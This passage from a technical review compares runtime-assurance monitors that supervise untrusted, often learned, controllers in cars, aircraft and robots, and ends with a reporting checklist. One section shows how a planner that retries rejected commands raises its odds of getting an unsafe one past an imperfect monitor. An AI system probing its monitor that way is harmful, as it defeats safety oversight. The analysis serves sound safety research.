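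Decision times can be compared only if they were measured on the same computer. Miller and colleagues used a laptop with a 2.4 GHz Intel processor, and Kim and colleagues used one with an Apple M4. Because both the computers and the tasks differ, ReachRTA's 97 milliseconds with an obstacle and the policy library's 6 milliseconds on the ice do not show which method is faster.

A faster computer can also change the usage share. Many monitors treat a late check as a failed one. If every check takes 60 milliseconds and the deadline is 50, the untrusted controller never acts. On a computer twice as fast, each check takes 30 milliseconds, and the same monitor can let the untrusted controller act.

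### What the monitor can observe

Poor sensors force a monitor to be cautious however good its rule is. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every rule. Take a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the probability that the monitor permits it in the unsafe state, and β the probability that the monitor refuses it in the safe state. Let δ measure how well the monitor's data can distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

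α + β + δ ≥ 1.

This is because the monitor cannot decide very differently in the two states if its data barely differ between them. If it permits the command with probability 1 − β in the safe state, it must permit the command with probability at least 1 − β − δ in the unsafe state.

In the car-following example with a closing speed of 6 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 11 m to brake in time. Coasting for another 0.1 seconds uses up 0.6 m, so coasting is safe at a gap of 11.9 m but not at 11.4 m. If the distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m, δ for one reading is about 0.2. A monitor that may permit coasting at most 1 percent of the time at 11.4 m can then permit it at most 21 percent of the time at 11.9 m. With an exact sensor, the monitor could always permit coasting at 11.9 m.

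The lookahead rules of Miller and colleagues start from a set of possible states, whereas RLRTA's network receives an observation of the vehicles. If that observation was exact, some of RLRTA's advantage over ReachRTA may come from better information. To rule this out, a test would have to give all the rules the same imperfect sensor readings.

Safe operation is still possible despite this limit. The monitor can permit only commands that are safe in both states, and hand over to the fallback if there are none. Engineers may also be able to show in advance that the vehicle never reaches the unsafe state.

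### Reading across the five scenarios

Miller and colleagues meet most of these conditions within each variant. All the rules supervise the same pair of controllers from the same start, in the same model and on the same laptop. The table shows which rule did best on three measures.

| Scenario | Highest usage share | Longest minimum time to collision | Fastest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | SimRTA in two variants, RLRTA in one | RLRTA | SimRTA |
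| Dubins | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
| Dubins with obstacles | ReachRTA | RLRTA | RLRTA |
| Aircraft | RLRTA | RLRTA | RLRTA |
| Fleet (no SimRTA result) | ReachRTA | RLRTA, unless ReachRTA's figure is in seconds | RLRTA |

RLRTA ranks first on all three measures only in the aircraft scenario, and no rule ranks first on the same measure in every scenario. RLRTA comes closest, as it is the fastest rule in every scenario except car following, where it is about 3 milliseconds slower than the fastest.

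The table does not show that learned switching works better in larger scenarios. ReachRTA has the higher usage share in the fleet scenario, which is the largest. The aircraft scenario also differs from the planar ones in several ways, including its obstacles and controllers, so the added dimension may not be the reason RLRTA succeeds there.

Miller and colleagues write that RLRTA can raise usage over ReachRTA and SimRTA, "often by more than 50%". The increase differs greatly between the two baselines. This table counts the variants, including the single fleet variant, and expresses each increase relative to the baseline, so going from 20 to 30 percent usage is an increase of 50 percent.

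| Baseline | Variants compared | RLRTA higher | Higher by more than 50% | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimRTA | 12 | 6 | 0 | 35% |
| ReachRTA | 13 | 9 | 5 | 350% |

The claim is reasonable for ReachRTA and wrong for SimRTA. All five large increases are in car following and the plain Dubins scenario. Over the random runs, which exclude SimRTA, RLRTA's usage exceeded ReachRTA's by more than 50 percent in three of five scenarios (car following, plain Dubins and aircraft). If "50%" meant percentage points, only two of the 13 comparisons with ReachRTA would qualify. SimRTA had violations in two of its 12 runs, which is a good reason to prefer RLRTA but does not support a claim about usage.

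Tuning may also have affected the comparison. Miller and colleagues optimised four of RLRTA's learning settings. Equal tuning of the lookahead rules would mean searching for the prediction time that gives the highest usage without violations.

### Hand-written and learned controllers

Runtime assurance is mainly meant for learned controllers, but many tests use a hand-written one.

| Test | Untrusted controller | Learned? |
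|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, all five scenarios | Control formulas | No |
| Kim and colleagues, ice and corridor | Path planners and trackers | No |
| Sarwar and colleagues, cruise control | Faulty cruise controller | No |
| Mehmood and colleagues, robots and F-16s | Optimisation for the robots, direct flight for the F-16s | No |
| Prebet and colleagues, car following | Network trained in a driving simulator | Yes |
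| Musau and colleagues, race cars | Two hand-written controllers and a network steering from images | In part |
| Jäger and colleagues, delivery robot | Deliberately faulty path tracker, then a network imitating a human driver | In part |
| Tsai and Hariri, driving missions | Planner with injected faults, then a trained driving network | In part |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, missed obstacles | Driving network | Yes |
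| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum and rover | Neural controller | Yes |

Whether a hand-written controller can substitute for a learned one depends on the claim. Wan and colleagues identify two conditions under which a safety guarantee holds for every possible untrusted controller. First, the monitor must determine a set of permitted commands at each step, with a small, known probability that the set contains an unsafe command. Second, the untrusted controller must be able to send the motors only commands from that set. The probability of a violation is then at most the sum of these probabilities over the run, plus the risk that the design-time proof of the fallback is wrong. Over 400 steps with a probability of one in a million each, the sum is 0.04 percent.

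If a rule has such a guarantee, replacing the untrusted controller affects usage and performance but not the safety bound. SimRTA, ReachRTA with the safe set, and RLRTA have no such guarantee, so their clean runs are evidence only for the states the hand-written controllers visited. RLRTA's network also learned from the outcomes of one pair of controllers, so engineers who replaced the untrusted controller would have to test the network again and perhaps retrain it.

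Replacing the learned controller with a short formula also makes SimRTA and ReachRTA look more practical, because the formula is much easier to simulate than a network that steers from camera images.

Unlike a fixed formula, a learned controller may also respond badly to inputs that differ from its training data, and the monitor can cause such inputs. If a driving network has always stayed near the centre of the lane, a fallback that swerves may return control at an angle the network has never encountered. The bang-bang controller applies the same formula from any angle, so a test with it would not reveal this problem.

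A learned planner may also submit another command when the monitor rejects the first. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe commands, and its errors are independent. If the planner submits ten different unsafe commands, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With fifty commands, it is about 92 percent. Wan and colleagues point out that this can happen without hostile intent, since retrying is a normal way to run such planners. The five scenarios use hand-written controllers that propose one command per step, so they don't test the effect of retries.

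### Training with the monitor switched on

A learner can come to rely on a monitor that corrects it during training. To study this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with two learning algorithms, four kinds of runtime assurance and five ways of including it in training, as well as with no runtime assurance. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested the trained agents with the monitor on and off. They concluded that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk of dependence. Monitors that switch to a backup at the edge of a precomputed safe region helped learning most.

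A later theorem explains why a policy can come to depend on a safety filter without any loss of performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes a command only if the command could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. The paper proves that a policy trained to optimality with this filter performs as well as the best possible safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on afterwards.

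In this setting, the learner receives the reward for the command that the filter applies. Suppose a car near a wall requests full throttle and the filter makes it brake at 3 m/s². The reward is the same as if the car had requested that braking, so training does not discourage requests for full throttle. Two policies can therefore drive identically with the filter on, even though one crashes without it and their usage shares would differ.

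The theorem covers fewer monitors than readers may assume from its wording. A rule that relies on one fallback is usually stricter than a perfect filter, so the theorem does not guarantee that the rule won't reduce performance.

Newer experiments generally favour training with the monitor that will be used later:

- In *FAITH* (2026), which also learns the filter, performance fell when the policy did not train through the filter. Safety fell slightly too, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe commands, which made a good filter harder to learn.
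- *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and afterwards, so that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.
- In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car's planner heavily at first and less as training progressed.
- In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing runtime assurance shortened the average interval between control updates, which the method tries to lengthen, from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart-pole task. This removed both the override and its penalty, in training and in use, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

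These findings make it harder to compare two monitors. If both supervise the same network, trained without a monitor, the untrusted controller stays fixed, but it has not adapted to either monitor. If each supervises a network trained with it, the test again compares pairs of monitor and network. Reporting both tests would show how much of the difference comes from adaptation.

### A shared set of problems: ARCH-COMP

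Researchers who verify neural controllers already compare their tools on common problems. ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition", has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 benchmarks and five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same benchmarks and four of those tools.

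Each benchmark fixes the equations of motion, a trained network, how often the network acts, a region of starting states, and a requirement with a time limit. A tool tries either to prove that the system meets the requirement from every state in the region or to find a run that violates it. If it does neither, the result is "unknown". Seven benchmarks involve vehicles, aircraft or spacecraft that must travel or avoid something.

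| Task | Starting region | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Gap of 79–100 m, speeds of 30–32 m/s | Keep a gap of 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel for 5 seconds while the leader brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | Small region about 10.5 units from the target | Reach the target region within 10 seconds | Three tools proved it |
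| VerticalCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | Intruder about 130 feet below, four descent rates | Keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten steps | Proved for slow descents, violated for fast ones |
| Airplane | Range of speeds and angles | Stay within limits on sideways position and angles for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Quadrotor | Within 0.4 units of the origin in each direction | Climb to a set altitude and hold it, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, one could not decide |
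| Navigation robot | Small square | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region at 6 seconds | Four tools proved it for a robustly trained network, two for an ordinary one |
| Spacecraft docking | 36-by-36 square, range of speeds | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool could decide |

The other five benchmarks are a rotating rigid body, a cart on a spring, a single pendulum, a double pendulum, and a pole balanced on a cart.

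Unlike Miller and colleagues' scenario, the cruise control benchmark includes a braking leader, but it is still easy for the controller. Even from the least favourable start, a follower that held its speed would have a gap of about 67 m after 5 seconds, and the required gap is about 52 m. The proofs therefore show that the tools can analyse this network, but they do not show that the network is good at avoiding collisions.

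The competition also shows that details of the problem can change the answer. In VerticalCAS, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, but some tools can analyze only one. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst. In the single pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that this system meets its requirement, while a fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the network as acting continuously.

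Sasaki and colleagues ran all the tools on the same server, and the code and results are public. Because the hardware and problems were the same as in 2025, they could attribute changes in running time to the software. JuliaReach, for example, now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 on one double-pendulum problem. But a tick in the results table may be for a changed version of a problem. CORA solved the cart-pole problem only after its developers had cut each side of the four-dimensional starting region to 40 percent of its length, which leaves less than 3 percent of the region's volume.

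These tools and runtime monitors give different guarantees. The tools analyse one fixed network before it is used, for a chosen starting region and a few seconds, with no fallback. Their proof no longer applies once the network is retrained. A monitor checks only the current situation and must decide within milliseconds, but with a recoverable set its guarantee covers any network for an unlimited time. The airplane network fails its benchmark, yet a monitor with a good fallback might make it safe to use. A tool that needs an hour to prove the quadrotor safe is useful before flight but too slow to serve as a switching rule.

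A runtime assurance benchmark could adopt the competition's fixed files, starting regions and common server. It would also need a safety controller, a deadline for each decision and a measure of how much the untrusted controller acts.

### A reporting checklist

1. Publish both controllers with all their settings. If methods use different fallbacks, describe the result as a comparison of pairs and add a test that changes only the rule.
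2. Run every rule from the same starting states, explain how they were chosen, and report separately any from which the fallback cannot keep the vehicle safe.
3. Give results for several lookahead lengths, and compare usage among settings that meet the same safety requirement.
4. Give every rule the same information about the state, with the same errors.
5. Test in at least one vehicle model that differs from the one the monitor uses for prediction.
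6. Time all rules on one computer, and state what happens when a decision is late.
7. Tune every method with equal effort, repeat any training with several random seeds, and test on new runs.
8. Compare the new rule with each baseline separately, and state whether differences are relative or in percentage points.
9. For a learned controller, state whether it trained with the monitor and how often it may retry, and report simulated results with the monitor on and off.
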